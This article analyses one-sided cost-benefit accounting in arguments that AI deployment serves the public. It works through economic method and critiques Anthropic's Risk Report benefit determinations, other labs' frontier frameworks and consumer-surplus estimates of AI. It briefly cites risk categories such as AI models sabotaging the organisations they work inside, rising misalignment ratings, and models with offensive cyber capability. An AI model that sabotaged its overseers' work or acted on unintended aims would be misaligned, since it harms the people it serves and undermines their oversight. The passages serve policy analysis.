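# One-sided benefit accounting in arguments that AI deployment serves the public

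## What a full account of costs and benefits contains

One-sided accounting is an argument from net benefit that counts either benefits or harms more broadly, or on weaker evidence, than the other. In debates about artificial intelligence, it usually appears in arguments for deploying a system, which means releasing it for people to use. A developer or a government lists what users stand to gain and concludes that the release serves the public, but leaves out losses to third parties, who are affected by the system but neither supply it nor choose to use it. Critics of AI can make the same mistake in reverse, by listing harms and ignoring what people lose if a useful system comes late or never.

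Economists have a standard method for drawing up both sides, called cost-benefit analysis. Its aim is to estimate net social benefit: all gains minus all losses, to everyone whose welfare counts, compared with a stated alternative. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024), in the *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* that it wrote for its own analysts, treats the method as a form of accounting for society as a whole. In symbols:

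NSB = Σᵢ Σₜ Σₛ dₜ · pₛ · (Bᵢₜₛ − Cᵢₜₛ)

The index i runs over people, t over years and s over possible outcomes. B is what person i gains in year t under outcome s, and C is what that person loses, both measured against the baseline, the state of the world without the decision. The weight pₛ is the probability of the outcome, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 50,000 enters the sum as 50. The weight dₜ is a discount factor that shrinks later amounts because, as EPA explains, people prefer to consume sooner and invested capital is productive. At 3 percent a year, a loss of 100 in thirty years counts as about 41 today. Leaving a person out of i or an outcome out of s gives them a weight of zero, and readers can't detect the omission from the total.

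### A worked example

Suppose users value an online service at $100 million a year. They pay $40 million for it, and the provider spends $25 million to run it. People who neither use nor provide the service lose $80 million because of it.

| Whose gains and losses count | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 − 40 | 60 |
| Provider | 40 − 25 | 15 |
| Users and provider | 60 + 15 | 75 |
| Outsiders | −80 | −80 |
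| Everyone | 75 − 80 | −5 |

A press release that credits this service with 100 of benefit is accurate, and so is a market study that finds 75 of gain. The 100 is a gross figure, which leaves out even the 25 of staff time and equipment that could have produced something else. The 75 subtracts that 25 but covers only the buyer and the seller. Neither figure shows that the service does good on balance, because the total is negative once its effects on everyone else are counted.

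The users' 60 is their consumer surplus, the value of the service to them beyond what they pay. Economists try to estimate this surplus when they total AI's benefits to users. The 40 that users pay is a transfer, a gain to the provider and an equal loss to the users, so it appears in the table twice with opposite signs and cancels out. Adding the provider's revenue to the users' valuation of 100, for a total of 140, would count the 40 twice. EPA warns against the corresponding error of counting a transfer as a cost.

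Some losses to outsiders are also transfers. When a new supplier drives down a price, established sellers lose exactly what their buyers save on each sale they still make. EPA treats such price effects as canceling out across society, provided that taxes, monopolies or other factors do not already distort the market, though it concedes that every market is distorted to some degree. Before adding a loss to the total, an analyst therefore has to look for a matching gain elsewhere as well as measure the loss.

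The 80 in the example has no matching gain. It is an external cost, meaning it falls on third parties and is not included in the product's price. EPA uses the case of a firm whose pollution harms households downwind. The cost to society of one more unit is the firm's marginal cost plus the marginal damage to the households. The firm considers only its own cost, so it produces too much.

A service that does more harm than good overall may still have uses worth keeping. Suppose the service in the original example, with its total of −5, has two kinds of use. The first is worth 70 to users, costs 15 to provide and does 20 of damage to others, for a net gain of 35. The second is worth 30, costs 10 and does 60 of damage, for a net loss of 40. A provider can profit from both, since users value each at more than it costs to run. Society would do best to keep the first and drop the second, but judging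 the service only as a whole leaves out that option.

External effects can also be good. Private markets undersupply things that benefit outsiders, such as parks. If an AI system helps people who never use it, their gains should be counted in the same way as the 80.

### Who counts, and compared with what

The 15, the 75 and the −5 describe the same service and differ only in whose gains and losses they include. Economists call this the question of standing, a term that goes back to *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* (Whittington and MacRae, 1986), whose hard cases included foreigners, criminals, future generations and nonhuman entities. A textbook chapter, *Standing and Perspective in CBA*, distinguishes the social view of a project from the investor's and the market's views, which are often called financial appraisal. A company is entitled to do a financial appraisal, but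 presenting the result as the social view is misleading.

No formula decides who has standing, meaning whose costs and benefits count. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis*, found that most government agencies give their analysts only permissive or vague guidance on it. According to EPA, the most inclusive answer is everyone whom a policy may affect, wherever and whenever they live, though in practice regulators often count only benefits to their own residents. EPA does insist that a group that has standing when analysts estimate costs should also have it when they estimate benefits. This rule is useful even to people who disagree about who should have standing.

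The baseline matters just as much. EPA defines it as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the proposed rule, so it is a forecast rather than a description of the present. It should describe a likely course of events. The example above rests on the unstated assumption that nothing would take the service's place if it didn't exist. Suppose instead that the same users would otherwise choose a rival service, which they value at 90, which also costs 25 to run and which harms no outsider. The baseline is then +65. If the new service replaces the rival entirely, the total falls to −5, a loss of 70. But if the rival does the same 80 of damage, the baseline is −15, and launching the same service is an improvement of 10.

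### Putting a price on a loss

Markets reveal what the users will pay. The outsiders' losses have no market price, so someone has to estimate the 80, using one of two measures. Willingness to pay is the most people would give to prevent the harm, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to put up with it. EPA expects the two to be close when the stakes are small compared with household wealth and substitutes are available. Otherwise they can diverge widely, partly because people can't pay more than they have.

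In the example, the difference could decide whether the service shows a net benefit. If the outsiders would demand 80 to accept the harm but could afford only 60 to prevent it, the service scores −5 on the first measure and +15 on the second. Choosing between the measures comes close to deciding whether the outsiders already had a right to be left alone or the provider already had a right to go ahead.

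Regulators account for deaths using the value of a statistical life, the sum they assign to small reductions in the risk of death, per expected death avoided. EPA illustrates the unit with a policy that cuts the risk of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, which adds up to one expected death avoided. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) gives a current figure of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). At that value, each person in EPA's example would pay $142 for the reduction. The figure applies to small changes in risk and does not measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death, or what a life is worth.

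EPA's value of a statistical life comes partly from surveys and partly from wage studies, which infer the price of risk from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. Those workers accepted the risk, unlike third parties. EPA lists whether a risk is voluntary as one of the features that can affect what people would pay to avoid it, but finds the evidence on such differences inconclusive and applies one value to everybody.

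### Winners, losers and compensation

Once the gains and losses have prices, an analyst needs a rule for judging the change. The strictest rule is the Pareto test, which a change passes if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The example fails this test, and so would almost any change that affects millions of people, because a single loser is enough to fail it.

Cost-benefit analysis therefore relies on a weaker rule, the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. As EPA states it, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, and if the losers could not pay the winners to give up the change and be as well off as they would be with it. The second condition is needed because a change and its reversal can both meet the first. The service fails the test because the winners have only 75 available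 to compensate losses of 80.

If the outsiders' loss is 70 instead of 80, the service passes the test with 5 to spare, but the outsiders are still 70 worse off. To pass, the winners only have to be *able* to pay the losers. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, calls the payments a theoretical possibility, and notes that some economists therefore prefer the name "potential Pareto improvement". EPA treats whether to actually compensate the losers as a separate value judgment for government. Showing that a deployment has positive net benefits therefore does not refute people who say it has made them worse off.

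Feldman also criticizes the test, pointing out that the imagined payments consist of money or goods, not well-being, so a loss of 70 to poor households may hurt more than a gain of 75 helps rich ones. The encyclopedia article *Cost–Benefit Analysis* describes as contentious the method's assumption that one person's advantage can fully make up for another's disadvantage. Lozada shows that impoverishing one party to an exchange can pass the Kaldor version of the test, and impoverishing the other party can pass the Hicks version.

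*Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights* defends one remedy, which is to weight gains and losses according to who receives them. If each dollar lost by the outsiders counted one and a half times, their loss of 70 would become 105, and the service would fail again. EPA counts every dollar equally, on the grounds that economists have no agreed formula for comparing one person's welfare with another's and regard the choice of weights as an ethical matter that they try to avoid. That is a fair reason to report the unweighted sum, but the sum still isn't neutral, because counting every dollar equally is also a choice of weights.

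### Three ways an account becomes one-sided

The simplest way to make an account one-sided is to leave out a class of cost. In the example, leaving out the outsiders' loss of 80 changes the total from −5 to 75. A document can describe a harm at length and still base its verdict on a total that includes only the effects somebody has priced. EPA observes that effects without a number have "an effective weight of zero" in the total. Critics of AI make the equivalent omission when they report only the loss of 80. If the outsiders had lost 60 instead, the service would have added 15 to social welfare, and a report of "60 of harm" would have been true but just as misleading as the press release.

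An account can also include every class of effect and still count benefits over a wider scope than costs. For example, a developer might credit a new model with the medical discoveries that AI may bring to the whole world over twenty years, then subtract only the harms that this model does to its own customers in its first year. Even if both lists are sound, the result is meaningless because they cover different people, periods and products. An opponent can make the reverse error by attributing the dangers of every future AI system to one modest product while counting only the benefits to its present users.

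The third fault is holding benefits and costs to different standards of proof. An analyst may count a benefit on the basis of a forecast or pilot study, but count a cost only after attributable damage has been demonstrated. EPA asks analysts for "equal effort" on the two sides, and says that even for a highly uncertain effect, zero is seldom the best estimate. In January 2026, however, the trade association NEFI (2026) reported that EPA would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone, because the estimates were too uncertain. If EPA still puts a dollar value on the costs of compliance, the total will be biased against regulation, whatever the true size of the health gains. In arguments about AI, an advocate may accept a projected cure and dismiss a projected accident, and an opponent may do the opposite.

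An account can treat benefits and harms equally and still assign them different probabilities. If the evidence for a benefit is stronger than the evidence for a harm, the probabilities in the formula should reflect that. Equal treatment also leaves room for a decision-maker to give extra weight to irreversible harms. If the account states this weight openly, readers can remove it and see what changes.

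### Why small losses go uncounted

Analysts can produce a one-sided account without intending to, because some effects are much easier to measure than others. Suppose that the 100 of value in the example goes to one million users, at $100 each, and that the 80 of loss falls on 40 million outsiders, at $2 each. The users know they benefit, and their subscriptions and renewals are evidence that the provider has every reason to publish. The outsiders may not notice their loss or know what caused it. EPA describes the same difficulty with air pollution, whose damage builds up over long periods, often far from the source, and is hard to trace to any one emitter.

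The imbalance is made worse because small average losses are harder to detect statistically than large average gains. Suppose people's circumstances vary enough to give any such measurement a standard deviation of $50. To detect an average loss of $2 with the usual thresholds (5 percent significance, 80 percent power), a researcher would need roughly 9,800 people in each of two groups. Detecting an average gain of $100 would take only a handful. A study of a few hundred people would probably find a clear benefit and "no significant harm", and a careless reader would record the harm as zero, even though the $2 losses add up to $80 million. EPA notes that small average effects, whether costs or improvements, can be large in total when they fall on enough people.

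The 40 million outsiders will not organise to pay for the service's cancellation, because each has only $2 at stake and the expense of bringing them together would use up the gain from a deal. Without that expense, a deal could benefit everyone. The outsiders stand to lose $80 million from a launch and the other parties stand to gain $75 million, so a payment of $77 million to cancel the service would leave both sides better off. The economist Ronald Coase argued that where property rights are clear and people can bargain, they will reach the efficient outcome whoever held the rights at the start.

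These effects do not always favour the technology. A tool that saves each of 40 million people a few minutes a month produces a gain that is as thinly spread as the $2 losses and as easy to miss. The benefits of a safer system are also easier to overlook than a fatal accident, because the accident has an identifiable victim and the people spared never learn that they were at risk.

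## How AI developers weigh benefits against risks when they deploy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the fullest account of how an AI company weighs benefits against risks before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). The account is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, whose version 3.4 took effect in July. The company writes there that it aims to ensure the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Read literally, this is a promise to estimate net social benefit, counting the benefits and costs to everyone.

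Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which its experts identify ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, test what the models can do, describe the safeguards and rate the remaining risk. Each report must also include a risk-benefit determination, which explains whether corresponding benefits justify the identified risks. Anthropic defines catastrophic risks as the most severe ones, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A report can therefore meet the policy's requirements without considering any less severe harms.

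The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They need a separate analysis of benefits only when Anthropic has found that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and defends going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also approve the report.

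### The February 2026 verdict

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first report under these rules. On the risk side, it covers four threats. AI models working inside powerful organisations might sabotage them, and automated research might advance fast enough to upset the balance of power between nations. Models might also help individuals or small groups make known types of chemical and biological weapons, or help better-resourced teams make new ones. Anthropic rated the risk from new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three risks as very low.

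Anthropic listed the public benefits it can provide because it is a leading AI company. It gives nonprofits discounts of 70 to 75 percent, supports life scientists, publishes safety research and methods that other developers can copy, and advises policymakers. It concluded that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep it in a position to provide such benefits.

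| Item | Treatment in the February determination |
|---|---|
| Four catastrophic threats | Counted as risks, rated low or very low |
| Faster AI development by rivals | Caveat, with no estimate |
| Harm to users, such as encouragement of delusions | Left to other research programmes |
| Effects of AI on jobs | Left to other research programmes |
| Electricity use | Absent |
| Anthropic's research on AI and jobs | Counted as a benefit |
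| Discounts, science partnerships, safety research, policy advice | Counted as benefits |
| Value of Claude to ordinary customers | Not counted |

The two rows on jobs show the problem most clearly. Anthropic's data on how AI affects work may well be useful, but the determination lists this research as a benefit and omits AI's effects on jobs, so job disruption is reflected only in the benefits.

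The listed benefits are also hard to measure. Suppose a nonprofit would have paid $10,000 a year for Claude and now pays $3,000. It gains $7,000 and Anthropic loses $7,000, so the discount is a transfer. Society gains only if the lower price leads to useful work that would not have happened otherwise. Anthropic reports that more than 10,000 scientists used its research connectors in 28 days. That figure shows demand, but not how much more the scientists learned than they would have with other tools.

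Anthropic applies a broader idea of cost when it considers restricting Claude. Its strongest filters target requests for help with known weapons. The company warns that extending them to every use that might help with new weapons could have "serious costs to society" by slowing beneficial life sciences research. It is unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would pass a societal cost-benefit test. Anthropic is right to count lost research, which is a real cost and easy to overlook. But the same accounting that includes a biologist whose question a filter blocks leaves out a person whose delusions a chatbot encourages.

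### Testing the defence

Anthropic can reply that it never set out to count everything. It says in the report that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and an appendix lists its work on self-harm, child safety, cyberattacks and employment. On a separate page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic describes another compliance framework that covers offensive cyber capability and harmful manipulation. It has also promised to cover the electricity price increases that its data centres cause, and if it keeps that promise in full, its neighbours will not bear that cost.

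This is a good reason for a catastrophic-risk team to concentrate on catastrophes, but it doesn't support a verdict about society as a whole. Dividing the work among several teams is harmless only if somebody combines their results. Anthropic could defend the more modest conclusion that the benefits of its work justify the catastrophic risks its models pose, but the phrase "societal cost-benefit test" implies a broader one.

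Even the modest conclusion depends on rough magnitudes, because an unlikely loss can still have a high expected cost. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss has an expected cost of $100 million. Anthropic says in its appendix that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages when choosing which threats to study, but the determination contains no such estimate and no figure for the benefits.

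Anthropic rightly tried to count only its differential impact, the good it does beyond what the rest of the industry would do anyway, which makes the benefit side smaller. But its list of benefits omits ordinary customers' consumer surplus, which may well be the largest. The February account is therefore incomplete on both sides, and a full one could turn out better or worse for Anthropic.

Anthropic has also published better evidence of benefits than it used in February. It is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' interests with the public's, according to its *Public Benefit Report* page. In the foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, promises "an honest accounting of our work". She reports that the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an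 hour instead of up to a day, and that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws. These examples describe changes in people's work, which discounts and user counts do not, but they are still gross benefits. The value of finding a flaw depends on whether someone repairs it and whether an attacker would otherwise have found it first.

If Anthropic counts only the good it adds, it should count the harm it adds in the same way. The main possible harm is that it accelerates AI development. Anthropic concedes in the February report that its models may help rivals build powerful systems faster, because rivals can train on Claude's outputs, learn from its designs or attract investors by pointing to its success. Those rivals may have weaker safeguards. The company says that faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation but may also preserve the lead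 of democracies over authoritarian states, and that it isn't obvious whether acceleration is good or bad overall.

Anthropic admits that it doesn't know whether acceleration is harmful or beneficial, though acceleration might outweigh every other effect in its assessment. It calls this a meaningful caveat but still concludes that its deployments pass. The admission undermines that conclusion, which follows only if acceleration is not strongly harmful, and the report does not establish this.

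Anthropic's last defence is that its case depends little on the benefits section for now, though it expects the section to become "more load-bearing" if risks rise. This reasoning holds if costs are close to zero, since almost any benefit is then enough to justify deployment. But the low ratings apply to only four threats, and nobody has shown that all the other costs are close to zero. If the benefits are small, even a modest omitted cost could outweigh them.

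### Higher risks, same verdict

Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* on 14 August 2026, covering models in use by 15 July. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company again concluded that its continued AI development passes a cost-benefit test.

Meanwhile, two of the four threats had moved up in severity, though neither rose above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is. Misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened, after Anthropic found a gap in its safeguards. The gap had lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic therefore believed, when it reached its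 February verdict, that some filters were running when they were not.

A judgment that the benefits of deployment outweigh the risks can still be sound after a risk rises from very low to low, if the benefits are large enough. Readers can't tell whether they are, because neither determination indicates how much worse the risks would have to become before they outweighed the benefits.

The list of benefits had grown by August. In Mowshowitz's summary, it includes support for state AI laws, limits on using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons, work on the character of Anthropic's models, engagement with the risks of labour disruption, and strong safeguards. The safeguards can easily be counted twice, because Anthropic already allows for their effect on its own models when it rates each risk. They add a separate benefit only if other developers copy them, which is how Anthropic described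 their value in February.

Mowshowitz welcomed the report's candour but gave the verdict little weight, because he thought Anthropic can't be objective about whether it should continue. He saw merit in several of the claimed benefits and thought much depends on how the company behaves in future. That future conduct is hard to include in an account of present deployments. If the main reason for staying at the frontier is to have influence when AI becomes more dangerous, most of the benefit has yet to arrive and depends on what the company does later.

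The August report also covers an internal model that customers may never use. Anthropic told Axios that its staff use the model heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and that the company has no plans to release it (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Such a model produces no consumer surplus directly, so the case for it depends on what it contributes to research and later products. People outside the company would still share the harm if the model sabotaged safety work or sped up a dangerous race.

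### The November threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for when AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In early November 2026, while preparing to go public, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models.

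The announcement did not reopen the August determination. Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any significantly redacted Risk Report on it. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must also delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither rule requires a new analysis of benefits. The fuller benefits analysis is still required only if Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and relies on a marginal-risk argument. Its next regular determination is due by mid-February 2027.

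So a company's published assessment of benefits against risks can predate its conclusion that AI is dramatically speeding up its own research. In February, Anthropic found acceleration the hardest caveat to analyse, and the November filing made that caveat more important.

### Who checks the benefits?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done most of the published outside review of these reports. METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the same section of the August report. METR's staff agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

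Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote a third review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. All three reviews deal with particular threats, and none is about the benefits section.

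Anthropic asks outside reviewers whether a report contains enough information to assess the identified risks, whether its reasoning is strong, where they disagree and how the company could reduce risk further. A reviewer could question the benefits when assessing the reasoning, but isn't required to. Anthropic's policy is also to choose reviewers for their experience with dangerous capabilities, which may not equip them to judge whether a discount for nonprofits creates new value.

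The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of any report or section. The Next Web reported in August that the Trust had not asked for one. Confidentiality would limit even a willing reviewer. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This worry is legitimate, because publishing the evidence might worsen the harm under study, but the redactions leave the public to take an important part of the evidence about risks on trust.

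### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other leading developers have similar policies, but the versions they published in 2025 contain nothing quite like Anthropic's determination. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 focuses on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff report on a model's capabilities and safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group then advises the company's leaders on whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and the leaders decide. OpenAI presents the framework as a way to unlock AI's benefits safely, but does not ask its staff to estimate those benefits.

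Google DeepMind came closer to cost-benefit language when it introduced its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. In the announcement, it spoke of weighing overall benefits against risks and warned that safeguards can slow innovation and reduce access. Anthropic counts the same drawback in its discussion of biology filters. Under the framework itself, the test for releasing a model that reaches a dangerous capability level is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A corporate governance body judges whether the argument is adequate.

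Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 supports considering both benefits and risks when deciding how to release a model, but its thresholds depend on whether the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. A leadership group reviews the remaining risk and approves the model, orders more testing or requires further safeguards.

At all four companies, insiders decide whether to deploy, using evidence that is mostly about danger. A company can reasonably leave benefits out of this decision, because if it keeps to a fixed limit on catastrophic risk, a hopeful forecast of cured diseases cannot justify exceeding that limit. Anthropic's approach gives benefits a formal role, so Anthropic needs better evidence about them than a company that only enforces a limit.

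A fixed limit on catastrophic risk allows every model that stays below it, including one that does widespread minor harm for little benefit. It can also block a model whose benefits would justify a slightly higher risk. A company that applies such a limit has shown only that a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable, so it should not call the model good for society on that basis alone.

### Two decisions about cyber capability

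In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not make generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This skill can help defenders repair software, but it can also help attackers break in. Anthropic therefore gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

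Anthropic adds in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. Under the policy's categories, it judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release. The policy's formal process leaves out the risk that kept Mythos Preview off the market. To its credit, Anthropic looked beyond that process, but this suggests that a developer relying on the process alone could have reached a worse decision.

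The omission remained four months later, in the August report. Ai.rud.is pointed out that the report has no separate chapter, rating or threshold for offensive cyber capability. Yet the report lists the careful handling of Mythos Preview among the benefits of Anthropic's being a frontier company. As with jobs, it counts the response to a danger as a benefit without counting the danger itself as a cost.

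OpenAI faced a similar problem with its Astra model. In August, Axios reported that the company was slowing the model's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and rated both "Critical" for cyber capability. This is the highest rating under the 2025 framework, which required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework bases release decisions on the strength of the safeguards, regardless of how much the model might benefit its users.

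In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that its own results supported the "Critical" rating. Both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the safeguards and used no active defenders, so the test measures what the models can do, not how much harm the released products will cause. To estimate that harm, an analyst would also need to know how often attackers get past the safeguards and how quickly potential victims repair their systems.

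Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to the same skill, which can be used for good or harm. Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview and for what, which kept some of the most valuable uses but gave up many ordinary ones. OpenAI gives far more people access and relies on safeguards to separate good uses from bad. Limiting access is safer if safeguards fail often. If they work well, it does more harm than broad access, because small companies and volunteers who maintain software go without a tool that could have protected them and their users. A proper comparison would need estimates of both the harm from failed safeguards and the protection lost by limiting access.

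### Safety cases that include benefits

Researchers in safety engineering have developed a more complete way to set out such decisions. A conventional safety case covers only harm. In *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2023) extended the method to the wider claim that using a system for its intended purpose, in its intended setting, is ethically acceptable.

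To support that claim, the developer first identifies everyone the system affects, including non-users. It then gives arguments and evidence about how each group benefits, what risk of harm each group still faces after safeguards, and how much the system limits people's control over their own lives. Transparency supports all these arguments, because nobody can check them without information about the system and how people decided to use it.

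The results become part of an argument about justice, in which decision-makers set out the benefits, risks and constraints for each group and ask whether the distribution is equitable. If one group bears much of the risk and receives little of the benefit, they have to change the system, change how people use it, or explain why the imbalance is acceptable. Porter, Habli and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi service, where passengers choose the ride but pedestrians and other road users share the danger.

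A project can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test and still fail this one. In the earlier example, an online service's users and provider gain $75 million while outsiders lose $70 million. Under the ethics assurance pattern, the developer would still have to explain why the outsiders should accept that loss without compensation. One answer would be to actually compensate them.

Habli and colleagues applied the idea to frontier models in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case treats safety alongside other values, such as privacy and equity, and makes the trade-offs between them explicit. An integrated case connects technical evidence about a model to the wider system and society in which people use it. A grounded case follows established safety practice, for example by tying each claim to a specific setting and requiring more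 evidence where the risk is greater.

The method would require Anthropic's reports to add separate entries for workers, people living near data centres, owners of vulnerable software, and the customers whose gains the February determination omitted. Anthropic would also have to show that the people exposed to a risk receive a fair share of the benefits, rather than only state in general terms that the benefits are worth having.

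The method is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a taxi service. A taxi company knows which streets its cars will use, but the developer of a frontier model can't list every use in advance, and the affected groups include almost everyone. The pattern also has no formula for deciding when a distribution is equitable. If a company's own staff identify the groups, collect the evidence and make the final judgment, they can still favour the answer that lets them deploy.

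## How totals of AI's benefits are calculated

Anthropic's February determination put no figure on the benefits of its models. Other analysts, including some at Anthropic, have estimated the benefits of AI in general, mostly by one of three methods. They ask users how much money they would want to give up AI, estimate the hours AI saves and price them at the going wage, or add up the spending and jobs that an AI project brings. Adding the results together can count the same gain twice. If a woman values a chatbot because it saves her two hours a week at work, her survey answer and the wage value of those hours both measure that benefit.

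### What users would accept to give AI up

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales are a poor measure of what the tools are worth to them. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues instead surveyed about 1,900 American users in March 2026, asking whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each user saw one sum, which the researchers drew at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

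The refusals trace out a demand curve. If 40 percent of people refuse $20, then 40 percent value a month of AI at more than $20. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the answers and took the area under it, up to $500, as the average valuation. The rest is multiplication:

annual consumer surplus = average monthly valuation × number of users × 12

For March 2026, this gives $124.50 × 115.3 million × 12, or $172 billion. A July 2025 survey gave an average of $98 and a total of $116 billion.

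The total depends as much on the number of users as on the value assigned to each. Collis and Brynjolfsson had already published a total of $97 billion for 2024, which Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes alongside the roughly $7 billion that four leading companies earned from generative AI in the United States that year. The blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) quotes the calculation behind the $97 billion, which used the same $98 a month but only 82 million users. The increase from $97 billion to $116 billion therefore came entirely from a higher user count.

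The average also doesn't show how unevenly people value AI. The median valuation in 2026 was only $11.48, so half of users would have given up AI for a month for that amount or less. Twelve percent refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average. A total should cover everyone, including them, but this means nearly half of the $172 billion depends on how a small group answered a hypothetical question. The $500 cap may also make the total too low, because some of these people may value AI at far more.

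Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate is not a full welfare analysis. It leaves out producers' gains and effects on other people, such as lost expertise or faster scientific discovery. Their $172 billion total is for AI as a whole, not for any one model. They found no significant difference in valuation between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests that many people would switch if one of them disappeared. A company that launches a new chatbot therefore can't multiply $172 billion by its market share and claim the result as the benefit of the launch.

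### When everyone else keeps the product

Respondents to this survey had to imagine giving up AI while everyone else kept it. That can inflate their answers, because they may be willing to pay partly to avoid falling behind everyone else.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this effect for TikTok and Instagram. In 2023 they ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, whose choices could have real financial consequences. The students first stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks. The researchers then described a larger study, which they would run if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. The students stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account if the researchers had asked all the other participants to do the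 same. Last, they put a value on having every participant's account deactivated, including their own.

| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave when other participants are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Payment offered for all participants to leave | $24 | $6 |

On the standard measure, then, four weeks of TikTok were worth $55 to the average user in the sample. Yet the same users would have paid $24 to be rid of it, provided that the others went too. The two answers are consistent once an analyst allows for what other people's use does to someone who stays off:

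value of the product existing = value of access while others have it + effect of others' use on a person without it

The standard measure values TikTok at $55 for the average student. That figure counts as a benefit avoiding the loss from being left out while others stay on, a loss equivalent to $79 that exists only because other people use TikTok. Subtracting it leaves the average student $24 worse off than in a world without TikTok. When asked why they stayed, users who would prefer such a world most often cited fear of missing out.

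The sample was far from typical. Only about half the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and women were over-represented. But students who thought the larger study more likely to happen put an even lower value on the platforms' existence. The researchers also repeated the experiment with map apps, whose users do little to make other people feel left out. The value of everyone having maps was lower than under the standard measure but still clearly positive, so the procedure doesn't make every product look harmful.

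Chatbots probably resemble maps in some uses and TikTok in others. Asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't affect people who cook without AI. But a student whose classmates write with AI, or a job applicant whose rivals polish their letters with it, may keep using it partly to avoid falling behind. To the extent that this is true, the $172 billion is too high. Researchers could find out by also asking survey respondents how much they would pay, or want to be paid, for *everyone* to give up AI for a month.

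### Hours saved, priced at the going wage

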